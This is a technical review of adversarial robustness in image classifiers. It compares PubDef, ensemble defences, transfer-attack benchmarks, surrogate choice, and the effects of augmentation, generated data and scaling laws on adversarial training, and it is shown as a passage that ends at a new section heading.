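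The attacker in this setting chooses from a finite list of pairs of source model and attack method, so the problem can be analysed as a game. In a small version with four source models and PGD as the only attack method, the defender trains four models, one against each source, and chooses among them at random. If both sides play as well as possible, the defender's accuracy is 73.0%. A single model trained on examples from all four sources does better, with accuracies of 96.3%, 90.4%, 94.6% and 96.0% against the four attacks.

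PubDef is based on that single model. Its loss adds the loss on the clean image to the loss on a transferred example:

L(f(x), y) + L(f(x_adv), y)

In the simplest version, the developer computes PGD examples against each source model beforehand, then at each training step picks a source at random and trains on an example made against it. This resembles ensemble adversarial training, but it uses multi-step examples and never attacks the model being trained.

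The choice of source models mattered most. Sitawarin and colleagues divide public models into four groups by how they were trained: ordinary training, adversarial training in ℓ∞, adversarial training in ℓ2, and training for robustness to corruptions such as noise or blur. They take one model from each group, except on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, where they use three sources because there are too few public ℓ2 models.

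They then tested the finished models against 264 transfer attacks, made by applying 11 attack methods to each of 24 public models, and reported accuracy under the most effective attack. They compared the results with those of the most robust models of the same architecture on RobustBench.

| Data set | Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | Worst of 264 transfer attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 96.3 | 0.0 |
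| CIFAR-10 | Best adversarially trained model | 85.3 | 68.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | PubDef | 96.1 | 88.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 81.5 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Best adversarially trained model | 68.8 | 32.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | PubDef | 76.2 | 50.8 |
| ImageNet | None | 80.4 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet | Best adversarially trained model | 63.0 | 36.2 |
| ImageNet | PubDef | 78.6 | 63.0 |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, PubDef costs less than two points of clean accuracy, while the adversarially trained models lose 11 and 17 points.

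The robustness also carries over to most attacks that PubDef didn't train on. On CIFAR-10, accuracy is 90.3% against the attacks used in training and 88.6% against the worst of all 264, a loss of 1.7 points. The loss is 1.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 7.6 on ImageNet. The developers compared attacks from all the public models when they selected their sources, so some of the other models were not completely new to the defence. The comparison led them to replace one source on CIFAR-100 and one on ImageNet, but none on CIFAR-10.

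One source from each group is enough. Using 8, 12 or all 24 sources raised accuracy under attack by only about one point and lowered clean accuracy by about the same amount. Accuracy under the worst attack fell by 28.5 points without the ℓ2 model and by 31.7 points without the corruption-robust model, but leaving out either of the other two groups did little harm.

### How reliable the comparison is

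The 27-point gap on ImageNet is probably overstated. The comparison model is a ResNet-50 released by Salman and co-authors in 2020, and the 24 public source models include a robust ResNet-50 from the same release. If the evaluation used this network as a source against itself, 36.2% is a white-box result. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) lists a white-box robust accuracy of 34.96% for Salman's ResNet-50, about one point lower, which is consistent with that explanation. The CIFAR-100 comparison has the same overlap between comparison and source models.

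The 20-point gap on CIFAR-10 is better evidence, because the comparison model there isn't among the listed sources. The ImageNet figure may still be the relevant one for someone who would otherwise deploy a downloaded robust model, because the attacker can download the same model. A developer who trains a robust model and keeps the weights secret should expect better than 36.2% against transfer attacks.

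An attacker who obtains PubDef's weights can reduce its accuracy to 0% by running PGD for enough steps. A company that ships the model inside a phone or a car can't rely on PubDef, because people can extract the weights from the device. A determined attacker could also collect data and train a private surrogate, and PubDef wasn't tested against that kind of attack.

PubDef is also weak against attackers who can query the model repeatedly. On CIFAR-10, the Square Attack with 1,000 queries reduced PubDef to 8.8% accuracy, compared with 67.3% for the adversarially trained model. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest combining PubDef with a defence that adds random noise to each input. With the larger of two noise levels, accuracy under the same attack was 79.8% for PubDef and 78.9% for the adversarially trained model, and PubDef's clean accuracy was about four points higher. Nearly all of PubDef's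 robustness in this test comes from the noise, and an attacker might overcome some of the noise by averaging over repeated queries.

An attacker could also combine several public models into one source. PubDef kept 91.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against three such combinations, so they were less effective than the best single source. More sophisticated combinations are still worth testing, since combined sources have worked very well in other studies.

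### What PubDef costs to train

If T is the time for one epoch of ordinary PGD adversarial training and N is the number of epochs, the approximate training times are:

PubDef: 16T + 0.2NT

PGD adversarial training: NT

The 16T covers making the examples in advance, with four source models, four altered versions of each training image and ten PGD steps per version. After that, each epoch takes a fifth as long as in PGD training because there is no attack to run.

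For 50 epochs, this gives 26T for PubDef and 50T for PGD training. For 200 epochs, the length of the CIFAR runs, it gives 56T and 200T. The two methods take the same time at 20 epochs, and PubDef is slower for shorter runs.

A developer can reduce the first term by making one altered version of each image instead of four. The total for 50 epochs is then 14T, and accuracy under attack falls by only 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on ImageNet. The examples are also reusable, so a developer who trains several models to compare settings has to make them only once.

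### Ensembles of voting models

DVERGE and TRS, by contrast, train ensembles in the usual sense, groups of models that classify each input together. An attacker who fools one member gains little if the others still classify the input correctly, so both methods try to prevent adversarial examples from transferring between members.

In DVERGE (2020), each member of the ensemble trains on adversarial examples made against the other members. An additional loss term encourages the members to compute different internal features from the same image. TRS (2021) replaces this term with two penalties on the gradients. One penalizes similarity between the gradients of each pair of members, so that an attack on one is less likely to work on the other. The other penalizes large gradients, which makes each member's loss smoother. Different gradients alone may not be enough, because when the loss curves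 sharply, the gradient at one point can fail to reveal weaknesses the members share.

Sitawarin and colleagues combined DVERGE and TRS with adversarial training and tested the resulting models with their transfer attacks. On CIFAR-10, DVERGE had 59.6% accuracy under the worst attack and TRS had 66.7%, both below the single adversarially trained model at 68.8%. Both had clean accuracy about two points higher than that model's. On CIFAR-100, TRS reached 39.1%, but DVERGE failed to train properly and had only 6.3% clean accuracy. DVERGE was designed for CIFAR-10, so this failure is better evidence that it is hard to tune on new data than that its underlying idea is flawed.

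These results come from the developers of a competing method, but they give no evidence that voting helps enough against transfer attacks to justify training several models together and running all of them on every input. Sitawarin and colleagues lacked the resources to train either method on ImageNet.

### PGD-trained models under transfer attacks

PGD adversarial training does not use other models, but it usually protects well against transfer attacks. Djilani and colleagues ran 13 black-box attacks on two ResNet-50 networks, one trained normally and one trained adversarially. They used 5,000 ImageNet images and a budget of 4/255, and counted an attack as successful if it changed the model's answer.

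LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks, succeeded on 90.11% of images against the ordinary network and 2.92% against the robust one. The other transfer attacks also stayed below 3% on the robust network. The Square Attack, which queries the target model, had the highest success rate against the robust network, at 16%. An attacker who can send many queries is a larger threat to a model like this one than an attacker who can only transfer examples.

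The same transfer attacks succeeded even less often against four more recent robust models, at most 1.14% of the time. These were large networks with more pretraining and stronger data augmentation. Size alone doesn't explain the low rates, because going from a ResNet-18 to a WideResNet-50 with the same kind of adversarial training made white-box attacks less successful but had no consistent effect on transfer attacks.

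White-box robustness is therefore a useful guide to transfer robustness, with one exception. The model ranked second under AutoAttack combines a robust network with an ordinary one to recover some clean accuracy, and it did worse than plain adversarially trained models against several transfer attacks. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ordinary network is the cause, because the attacks were computed on ordinary networks that resemble it. A developer who combines models in this way should run transfer tests on the combination.

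A newer benchmark reports much higher attack success rates, but they aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran dozens of transfer attacks from an ordinary ResNet-50, with success rates of about 39% to 61% on an adversarially trained model. They allowed a budget of 16/255, four times the earlier one, and counted every wrong answer on an altered image as a success, including images that the model may already have misclassified unaltered.

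The table shows success rates in percent for three of the attacks. The third attack is the strongest of those that transform the image.

| Target | Basic iterative attack | With momentum | Strongest transformation attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vision transformer | 7.5 | 14.5 | 90.6 |
| Adversarially trained model | 39.7 | 40.6 | 60.9 |
| Randomized smoothing | 26.2 | 27.4 | 69.4 |
| HGD, which denoises the input | 5.9 | 17.9 | 98.1 |
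| DiffPure, which cleans the input with a diffusion model | 8.7 | 13.3 | 88.9 |

The basic attack hardly transfers to the ordinary transformer, so most of the adversarially trained model's 39.7% error under it was probably there before the attack. The strongest attack raises that error by about 21 points, but it adds 92 points on HGD, a denoising defence like the one that won the 2017 competition. Adversarial training looks like the worst defence in the table under the basic attack but is the best under the strongest. A developer who tests only with old transfer attacks could easily choose the wrong defence.

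Wang and colleagues also found that several newer attacks do worse than older ones under the same conditions. The inventors of the newer attacks had missed this because they compared them with weak alternatives. Publication date is therefore a poor guide when choosing attacks for a test.

### Do robust models make stronger attack sources?

The benchmarks above mostly used ordinary networks as sources. An attacker could use a public robust model instead, but researchers have disagreed about whether that helps. Some papers have argued that a small amount of adversarial training makes a network a better source. Others, including RobustBench, have found that examples computed on robust networks transfer poorly.

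Djilani and colleagues show that whether ordinary or robust surrogates produce more successful attacks depends on the target. Against an ordinary ResNet-50, ordinary surrogates had success rates 35.19 points higher on average than very robust ones. Against robust targets, the robust surrogates' success rates were 6.42 points higher on average. The table shows this pattern for two attacks. Ghost varies the surrogate's internal connections, while BASES combines several surrogates and adjusts their weights using a few queries to the target.

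| Target | Attack | Ordinary surrogates (%) | Robust surrogates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Ghost | 49.36 | 17.95 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | BASES | 81.08 | 17.94 |
| Robust Swin-L | Ghost | 0.53 | 8.16 |
| Robust Swin-L | BASES | 1.26 | 12.55 |

This fits the earlier result from Mądry and colleagues, whose robust CIFAR-10 network was much more vulnerable to examples from a second robust network than to those from an ordinarily trained copy. In the PubDef experiments, adversarially trained models also shared weaknesses. Changes computed on two models pointed in more similar directions when both were ℓ∞-trained, or both ℓ2-trained, than when the models came from different groups.

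The claim about *slightly* robust surrogates may also be correct. Transfer seems to work best when the surrogate's gradients resemble the target's and its loss is smooth. A little adversarial training could smooth the loss without changing the gradients much, while a lot would produce gradients unlike those of an ordinary target. Djilani and colleagues describe their results as complementary to the work on mildly robust surrogates, because they tested only very robust ones. Results for the LGV attack also hint that slight robustness may help. LGV briefly retrains the surrogate before using it, which may remove some of the surrogate's robustness, and the attack's success rate against the ordinary ResNet-50 fell only from 87.39% to 81.34% when it started from a robust surrogate.

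The disagreement matters to developers mainly when they choose surrogates. A transfer test of a robust model should include robust surrogates, because ordinary ones can make the model look up to fifteen times safer than it is. Training on other models' examples needs a similar mix of source models. In the PubDef experiments, training on an ℓ2-robust source alone gave over 80% accuracy against attacks from ℓ∞-robust models, but training on an ℓ∞-robust source alone gave little protection against attacks from ℓ2-robust models.

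## Adding augmented and generated data to adversarial training

A developer can enlarge the training set no matter which model the adversarial examples are made against. Most of the evidence comes from PGD training, usually with the TRADES loss. Extra images have raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than any of the loss changes described so far.

### Why robustness needs more data

A simple model shows why a robust classifier may need more training examples than an ordinary one. *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process* (Ouyang, Xie and Cheng, 2023) uses a version that Schmidt and co-authors analysed in 2018. It has two classes, labelled +1 and −1, whose average inputs are μ and −μ. Each input is its class average plus random noise with standard deviation σ in each entry. A linear classifier learns its weights by multiplying each training input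 by its label and averaging the results.

Suppose each input has 10,000 entries, every entry of μ is 1, σ is 5, and the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. Each entry is weak evidence of the label because the noise is five times as large as the signal. The table shows how the classifier performs with different numbers of training examples.

| Training examples | Average absolute weight | Average signal per entry, after the attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
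|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.07 | 1 − 0.5 × 4.07 = −1.03 | over 99.9% | about 0% |
| 5 | 1.96 | 1 − 0.5 × 1.96 = 0.02 | nearly 100% | about 56% |
| 10 | 1.51 | 1 − 0.5 × 1.51 = 0.25 | nearly 100% | over 99% |

One example is enough for clean accuracy because the noise in the weights is positive as often as negative, so over 10,000 entries it mostly cancels out in the score. But an attacker lowers the score by ε times the sum of the *absolute* weights, as in the linear example at the start, so there the noise doesn't cancel out. It makes the sum larger, and only more data makes the weights less noisy.

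The gap widens as inputs get larger. With 100 times as many entries, σ could rise to about 16 without reducing the clean accuracy of the one-example classifier, but robustness would then take about ten times as many examples as before. In this model, the number needed grows with the square root of the number of entries. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) cites Schmidt and co-authors for the broader conclusion that the data needed for robust training grows polynomially with the number of input dimensions. The model explains the direction of the effect but can't predict how many images a real network needs, because photographs are not Gaussian noise around two averages.

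### The order of work

Adversarial training on an enlarged data set goes through these steps:

1. Collect or generate the extra images, if there are any.
2. Label them. Some generators produce an image for a requested class. For other images, an ordinary classifier trained on the original data supplies the label, which is then called a pseudo-label.
3. Fill each training batch with fixed shares of original and extra images.
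4. Apply random transformations, such as crops and flips.
5. Compute PGD examples from the resulting images against the current weights, then update the weights.

Gowal and colleagues write the objective as a weighted sum, in which α is the share of original images:

α · (worst-case loss on original images) + (1 − α) · (worst-case loss on generated images)

The attack comes after augmentation because it has to find the worst change to the image the network will see. Cropping the image or pasting a patch into it after the attack would remove part of the perturbation and leave the rest badly matched to the new picture. The budget ε limits only the attack's change, so a transformation can blank out a quarter of an image without using any of the budget.

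### Cutout, CutMix and weight averaging

The usual transformation for CIFAR-10 adds a four-pixel border to the image and takes a random 32-by-32 crop, often with a random horizontal flip. Three stronger methods work well in ordinary training. Cutout blanks out a random patch, CutMix replaces a patch with part of another image, and MixUp blends two whole images. In adversarial training, however, Rice and colleagues, as well as two other groups, found that such methods did no better than plain cropping with early stopping.

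Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, got all three to work by combining them with weight averaging. The training code keeps a second copy of the weights, θ′, and after every update moves it slightly towards the current weights θ:

θ′ ← τ · θ′ + (1 − τ) · θ

The developer deploys the averaged weights θ′. With τ = 0.999, about two thirds of the average comes from the last 1,000 updates, or roughly ten epochs at the batch size of 512 used in these experiments.

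Older weights therefore fade from the average. Under plain cropping, robust overfitting starts soon after the learning rate drops, and the worse weights that follow gradually replace the better ones in the average. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, a revised account of the same experiments, propose that averaging helps most when robust accuracy holds steady between epochs, because the average then behaves like a vote among many equally good networks. They found that successive versions of the network had the same total accuracy but made mistakes on different images. A vote can be more accurate than its members only if their mistakes differ in this way.

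The training curves support this explanation. Without averaging, MixUp's robust accuracy peaked lower than plain cropping's but didn't decline afterwards, and with averaging it overtook plain cropping. CutMix without averaging peaked at about the same level as plain cropping and also didn't decline, and it gained the most from averaging. Cutout still overfitted, and averaging helped it less.

The final test used AutoAttack's two PGD components and one further attack, on a WideResNet with 28 layers and a width factor of 10 (WRN-28-10). Over ten training runs each, robust accuracy averaged 54.44% with plain cropping and 57.50% with CutMix, with standard deviations of 0.39 and 0.24 points. CutMix raised robust accuracy by 2.9 to 3.6 points on four networks with 36 million to 267 million weights, and it raised clean accuracy too. MixUp raised robust accuracy by only 0.9 points. AutoAugment and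 RandAugment, which apply mixtures of transformations tuned for ordinary training, lowered it.

### Separating the share of CutMix from that of generated images

Rebuffi and colleagues report their largest improvement, 7.06 points, on a network with 267 million weights (WRN-70-16). Much of the improvement comes from a million images generated by DDPM, a diffusion model trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. The table gives robust accuracy in percent, for perturbations of up to 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 128/255 in ℓ2.

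| Added to plain cropping | WRN-28-10, ℓ∞ | WRN-70-16, ℓ∞ | WRN-28-10, ℓ2 | WRN-70-16, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.44 | 57.14 | 72.56 | 74.50 |
| CutMix | 57.50 | 60.07 | 76.12 | 76.66 |
| Generated images | 60.73 | 63.58 | 77.37 | 78.31 |
| Both | 60.73 | 64.20 | 78.69 | 80.38 |

On the larger network under ℓ∞, CutMix alone adds 2.93 points, generated images alone add 6.44, and the two together add 7.06. Because the gains partly overlap, CutMix adds only 0.62 points on top of generated images, while generated images add 4.13 on top of CutMix. On the smaller network under ℓ∞, CutMix adds nothing on top of generated images. It helps more under ℓ2, where it adds 1.3 and 2.1 points on top of generated images.

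The runs without extra data also used weight averaging, so the 7.06 points don't include the benefit of averaging itself. The runs with generated images lasted twice as many epochs, but this probably doesn't explain the gain, because longer training without extra images tends to lower robust accuracy.

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, seem to contradict the CutMix result. They trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with a million images generated by EDM, a newer diffusion model, and compared six kinds of transformation.

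| Transformation | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Padding, cropping and flipping | 91.12 | 63.35 |
| Cutout | 91.25 | 63.30 |
| IDBH | 91.08 | 63.24 |
| RandAugment | 91.14 | 63.12 |
| AutoAugment | 91.23 | 62.86 |
| CutMix | 91.08 | 62.81 |

None of the augmentations beat the plain recipe. Repeated runs of the plain recipe had a standard deviation of 0.12 points, so Cutout and IDBH are level with it, while CutMix and AutoAugment are probably slightly worse. Wang and colleagues say this contradicts earlier research and suggest that the benefit of augmentation depends on the implementation.

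The results mostly agree when the network is the same. Rebuffi and colleagues also measured no ℓ∞ gain from CutMix on a WRN-28-10 with generated images. With extra real photographs, CutMix lowered that network's robust accuracy from 63.05% to 62.06%, but raised the WRN-70-16's from 65.88% to 66.56%. A small network already has more data than it can fully use, and CutMix makes the images harder to learn from. The generated images have also removed most of the robust overfitting, the problem CutMix solved. Wang and colleagues didn't test transformations on the larger network, where a small gain is more likely.

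Other differences could account for the remaining half a point. Wang and colleagues trained for 400 epochs instead of 800, used a different implementation and better generated images, and softened the target labels.

IDBH, the third method in the table, is an augmentation that Li and Spratling designed for adversarial training in 2023. It combines shifted crops, changes of colour and shape, and random erasing. *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023) lists its robust accuracy under the strongest attack reported as 50.66% at the best epoch and 50.00% at the last. This small drop means that there was almost no robust overfitting, even without weight averaging. With a different training loss, IDBH reached 51.54% without averaging and 52.30% with it. Weight averaging seems to help but not to be essential when an augmentation suits adversarial training.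 Wang and colleagues agree that IDBH is the strongest of these methods when there is no extra data.

### Four augmentation schemes compared in 2026

In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) trained seven kinds of robust model under each of four augmentation schemes, with the same network (WRN-34-10), training budget and three random seeds. One of the schemes, AugMix, blends several randomly transformed copies of an image. The table shows AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 for three of the methods. IKL-AT is related to TRADES but uses a modified KL divergence, and TRADES-EMFF adds a way of combining evidence from several sets of features.

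| Method | Basic (%) | Cutout (%) | AutoAugment (%) | AugMix (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 51.63 | 52.07 | 50.68 | 52.17 |
| IKL-AT | 56.18 | 55.85 | 55.91 | 55.38 |
| TRADES-EMFF | 50.35 | 51.81 | 51.23 | 49.90 |

No augmentation scheme is best for all three methods. Changing the scheme changes a method's robust accuracy by 0.8 to 1.9 points, while the methods differ by up to 5.8 points under the same scheme. With adversarial weight perturbation, Cutout raised the robust accuracy of TRADES by half a point but lowered that of plain PGD training by almost a point. Several of these differences are close to the variation between seeds.

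Plain TRADES also varied much more between runs with AugMix. It averaged 47.71% with a standard deviation of 7.76 points, compared with 52.92% and 0.35 points under the basic scheme, so at least one of the three AugMix runs must have gone badly wrong. It is safer to train more than one model before trusting a result from this combination.

The comparison leaves out CutMix, the best-supported transformation. For the other transformations, it suggests that augmentation is worth tuning together with the loss when there are no extra images, and that a published gain under one loss may not hold under another.

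### Pseudo-labelled photographs

Carmon and co-authors, along with several other groups, showed in 2019 that unlabelled images can make adversarial training more effective. Carmon and co-authors first train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images and use it to assign a pseudo-label to each unlabelled one. They then run adversarial training on both sets.

A classifier that isn't robust can help to train a robust one because it only needs to label clean inputs accurately, which takes much less data to learn than robustness does. In the Gaussian example, the classifier trained on one example had almost no robust accuracy, but it labelled more than 99.9% of clean inputs correctly. It could therefore label nine further inputs with hardly any mistakes, and averaging all ten would give a classifier with over 99% robust accuracy.

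Rebuffi and colleagues added 500,000 extra photographs to the CIFAR-10 training data from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection that CIFAR-10 came from. Robust accuracy rose from 54.44% to 63.05% on the WRN-28-10 and from 57.17% to 65.88% on the WRN-70-16, and robust overfitting disappeared.

Few developers will have extra images that match their own data this closely. The collection's owners have also withdrawn it because it contained offensive images. Gowal and colleagues give the withdrawal as one reason for using generated images instead.

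### Generated images and the mixing ratio

Transformed images add limited information because they stay close to the originals. Rebuffi and colleagues took 10,000 images from each source and used a measure of visual similarity to find each one's nearest neighbour among the training images, the test images and the other images from the same source. The nearest neighbour was a training image for 96% of MixUp images, 94% of Cutout images and 84% of CutMix images. New photographs should be as close to test images as to training images, and this held for the Tiny Images photographs, of which 30% were nearest to a training image and 29% to a test image.

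Gowal and colleagues used the same basis to compare five ways of generating a million images, but with a slightly different similarity measure. Each generator was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. FID measures the statistical difference between generated and real images, and lower is better. The last column shows the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 trained with the images.

| Generator | FID | Nearest neighbour is a test image (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
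|---|---|---|---|
| No generated images | – | – | 54.44 |
| Random draws from a Gaussian fitted to each class | 117.62 | 0.22 | 55.37 |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 12.14 | 55.51 |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 14.81 | 55.99 |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 27.22 | 58.17 |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 29.17 | 60.73 |

The Gaussian images are unrecognisable, colourful blurs, yet they still add almost a point. StyleGAN2 has a better FID than DDPM but gives a smaller gain. Gowal and colleagues suggest that it has memorised some of the training images, which would make its output realistic but less new. FID is therefore a rough guide when comparing different kinds of generator.

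The best share of original images depends on the generator. With the Gaussian blurs, 80% worked best, and the blurs stopped helping when originals made up less than half of the data. With DDPM images, a mix of about 30% original and 70% generated images worked well, and training on generated images alone beat training on the originals alone. A higher share of originals makes the training data more realistic but adds less that is new.

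Mixing in generated images reduces repetition. In 800 epochs of 50,000 images each, the network trains on 40 million images, counting repeats. Without extra data, it trains on each original 800 times. If 30% of those 40 million are originals and the rest come from a set of one million generated images, it trains on each original 240 times and each generated image 28 times, with the same number of updates.

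The pseudo-labels don't have to be perfect. The usual labelling classifier was 95.68% accurate on the CIFAR-10 test set. When Gowal and colleagues replaced it with one that was only 74.47% accurate, the WRN-28-10 still reached 58.15% robust accuracy, almost four points more than without generated images. They say that for the method to work, the generator must also cover the full range of realistic images and rarely produce one that is already adversarial to the labelling classifier. Randomly generated images are seldom adversarial in this way, since attackers without gradients need thousands of attempts to find such images.

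With 100 million DDPM images and longer training, the WRN-70-16 reached 66.10%, slightly more than it had reached with real photographs from Tiny Images and plain cropping. A small ResNet-18 rose from 50.64% to 58.50% and scored higher than the much larger WRN-70-16 trained without extra data.

The gains on other data sets were smaller or harder to interpret. Robust accuracy rose by 4.1 points on SVHN, the house-number data set, and by 5.1 on Tiny-ImageNet. However, the Tiny-ImageNet generator was trained on all of ImageNet, which contains many more images than the classifier's training set. Wang and colleagues measured the effect of this extra data using EDM. A generator trained only on Tiny-ImageNet raised robust accuracy from 21.56% to 23.40%, while one trained on ImageNet raised it to 31.30%, so most of the benefit there came from the additional real data. A developer who uses a pretrained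 generator should therefore count its training images as external data when comparing results.

On full ImageNet, at a perturbation budget of 4/255, adding five million generated images raised the robust accuracy of a ResNet-152 only from 44.44% to 45.30%. The stronger ImageNet models that Djilani and colleagues tested, such as a robust Swin-L transformer, instead used larger networks, more pretraining and stronger augmentation. The evidence that generated images help is much stronger for small images than for full-size photographs.

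### How quantity and quality affect the result

Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs with different numbers of EDM images. The table shows AutoAttack accuracy at the best and last epochs.

| Generated images | Best epoch (%) | Last epoch (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37 | 45.29 |
| 50,000 | 55.71 | 48.85 |
| 100,000 | 58.85 | 53.42 |
| 200,000 | 59.91 | 59.11 |
| 500,000 | 62.76 | 62.77 |
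| 1 million | 63.35 | 63.50 |
| 5 million | 64.05 | 64.05 |
| 50 million | 64.53 | 64.51 |

The first 500,000 images add more than eight points and remove robust overfitting, while the next 49.5 million add less than two points. The one-million-image set contained only the fifth of five million images that a classifier scored highest, while the larger sets were unfiltered. It may therefore have given better results than a random million images would.

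More images become useful again when training lasts longer or the network is larger. With 20 million generated images and larger batches, accuracy rose from 63.69% after 400 epochs to 65.66% after 800 and 67.31% after 2,400. Without generated images, training for 800 epochs instead of 400 lowered the best result from 54.57% to 53.13%. The best model in the paper, a WRN-70-16 trained on 50 million images for 2,000 epochs, reached 70.69% robust accuracy and 93.25% clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the same approach raised the best robust accuracy achieved without external data from 34.64% to 42.67%.

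Wang and colleagues varied the quality of the generated images by changing how many denoising steps EDM used for each one, while keeping the number of images at one million.

| Steps | FID | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.54 | 57.78 |
| 10 | 2.48 | 62.81 |
| 20 | 1.82 | 63.35 |
| 40 | 1.88 | 63.03 |

Within one generator, robust accuracy closely tracks image quality as measured by FID. Even the poor images from five sampling steps raised robust accuracy by more than three points over using no extra images, and there is no reason to use more than 20 steps. Specifying a class for each image also helped. At 20 steps, images generated without a class and labelled afterwards gave 62.45% robust accuracy, about 0.9 points less than images generated with one.

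Adding plentiful data also changes which training settings work best. With five million generated images, raising the batch size from 128 to 2,048 increased robust accuracy from 63.90% to 65.50%, although the best size without extra data is usually 128 or 256. Early stopping makes little difference with plentiful data because the best epoch is close to the last. In TRADES, raising the weight β above 5 no longer improved robustness. Going from β = 5 to β = 8 left robust accuracy about the same and lowered clean accuracy by 0.9 points. A developer who adds generated images to an existing training script should retune these settings.

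Realistic generated images may not be the most useful for adversarial training. Ouyang and colleagues prove that, in the Gaussian model, the best synthetic data for robustness has a different average from the real data. When every entry of the real average μ exceeds ε, the best synthetic average is proportional to μ with ε subtracted from each entry. For example, if μ = (2, 0.6) and ε = 0.5, the synthetic average should be proportional to (1.5, 0.1). Training on such data makes the classifier rely less on the second entry, which an attacker can almost cancel. Moving the two synthetic classes further apart reduces the error even more.

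They apply the idea to images by steering a diffusion model towards pictures that are easier to tell apart, aiming to need fewer of them. This would save a lot of time, since they estimate that generating 100 million DDPM images takes more than 99 GPU-days. But the proof covers only linear classifiers on Gaussian data, and the FID results from Wang and colleagues suggest that realism remains a good target in practice.

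### Scaling laws for adversarial training

A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to balance network size, data quantity and image quality. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted formulas that predict the result of training from these three quantities. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on sets of 5 million to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images. Seven versions of the generators produced images with FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54. The researchers measured 233 combinations of network and data set, and with rare exceptions each network saw every image only once.

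Their main formula for the loss under attack can be written as:

L = A / Nᵃ + B · (1 + FID)ᶜ / Dᵇ + E · (1 + FID)ᵈ

N is the number of weights in the network and D the number of training images. The other letters, apart from FID, are constants fitted to the results. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data set grows. The third doesn't depend on either size, so it sets a floor. Lower-quality images raise the floor, from a fitted value of 0.48 for perfect images to 0.56 at an FID of 1.76.

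The formula accurately predicted the loss on two data sets not used to fit it. It fitted poorly when the researchers included the worst images (FID 35.54), so they added a more complicated version in which low-quality data stops helping sooner. Both versions led to similar recommendations.

Training takes roughly 7,822 × N × D floating-point operations (FLOPs), where N is the network size and D is the number of images. With good images, the best values of N and D both grow at about the square root of the compute, so a developer with four times the compute should roughly double both. With the worst images, most of the extra compute should go into a larger network, according to a simpler fit, because more bad data adds little.

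By this standard, the 70.69% model from Wang and colleagues was too large for the amount of data it trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues exceeded its robust accuracy with 20% fewer training FLOPs and 70% fewer FLOPs per prediction. With the same training compute, their network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million reached 71.59%. Their generated images also had a slightly lower FID, which probably accounts for part of the improvement. A network half the recommended size needs only about 10% more training compute to reach the same predicted loss, which is often worthwhile for a model that has to run many times.

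Their best model was a WRN-94-16 trained on 500 million samples, with one real image for every seven generated ones. It reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under AutoAttack, a record for CIFAR-10 when they published it in 2024. Another model trained only on generated images reached 71.7%, so real images help but are not essential at this scale.

The same formulas predict that scaling will soon stop being practical. Even with unlimited perfect data, robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Reaching the level that Bartoldson and colleagues estimate for humans would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs, or around 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors of the time. The exact number of years means little, because their best model used a little over 10²¹ FLOPs and the forecast extends the fitted curve to about a billion times more compute than anyone had tested. The slow growth in robust accuracy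 within the tested range is better established, and it supports their conclusion that further progress needs better training algorithms, architectures and generators. All the runs used WideResNets on CIFAR-10, so the best balance between network and data could differ for transformers or larger images.

### How many of the attacked images can people classify?

Bartoldson and colleagues also asked whether the predicted ceiling near 90% came from a flaw in the formula or from the benchmark itself. AutoAttack had fooled their best model on 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to classify these altered images.

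The three people would have averaged 90.46% on the full test set if they had classified all the other 7,371 images correctly, which implies that they got about 64% of the difficult images right. They scored about 25 percentage points higher on the unaltered versions, so the attack made many of the images harder for people too. GPT-4 classified 44% of the altered images correctly.

The researchers counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four participants gave the original label, or one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, the model and most participants gave the same wrong label, because the attack had produced something that looked like another class. An attack with a budget of 8/255 could turn a picture of a horse into a convincing picture of a different animal.

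The human figure of 90.46% is a rough estimate. The participants were a few members of the research team, and the study assumed they would make no mistakes on the remaining images. The attack also targeted the network instead of the people, so the figure doesn't measure human robustness in the sense used for models.

Invalid images explain only part of the model's errors, since people could still recognise 1,902 (72%) of the images that fooled it. Removing the 727 invalid images from the benchmark raised the model's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%, leaving a gap of about 17 points.

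## The price in clean accuracy and compute

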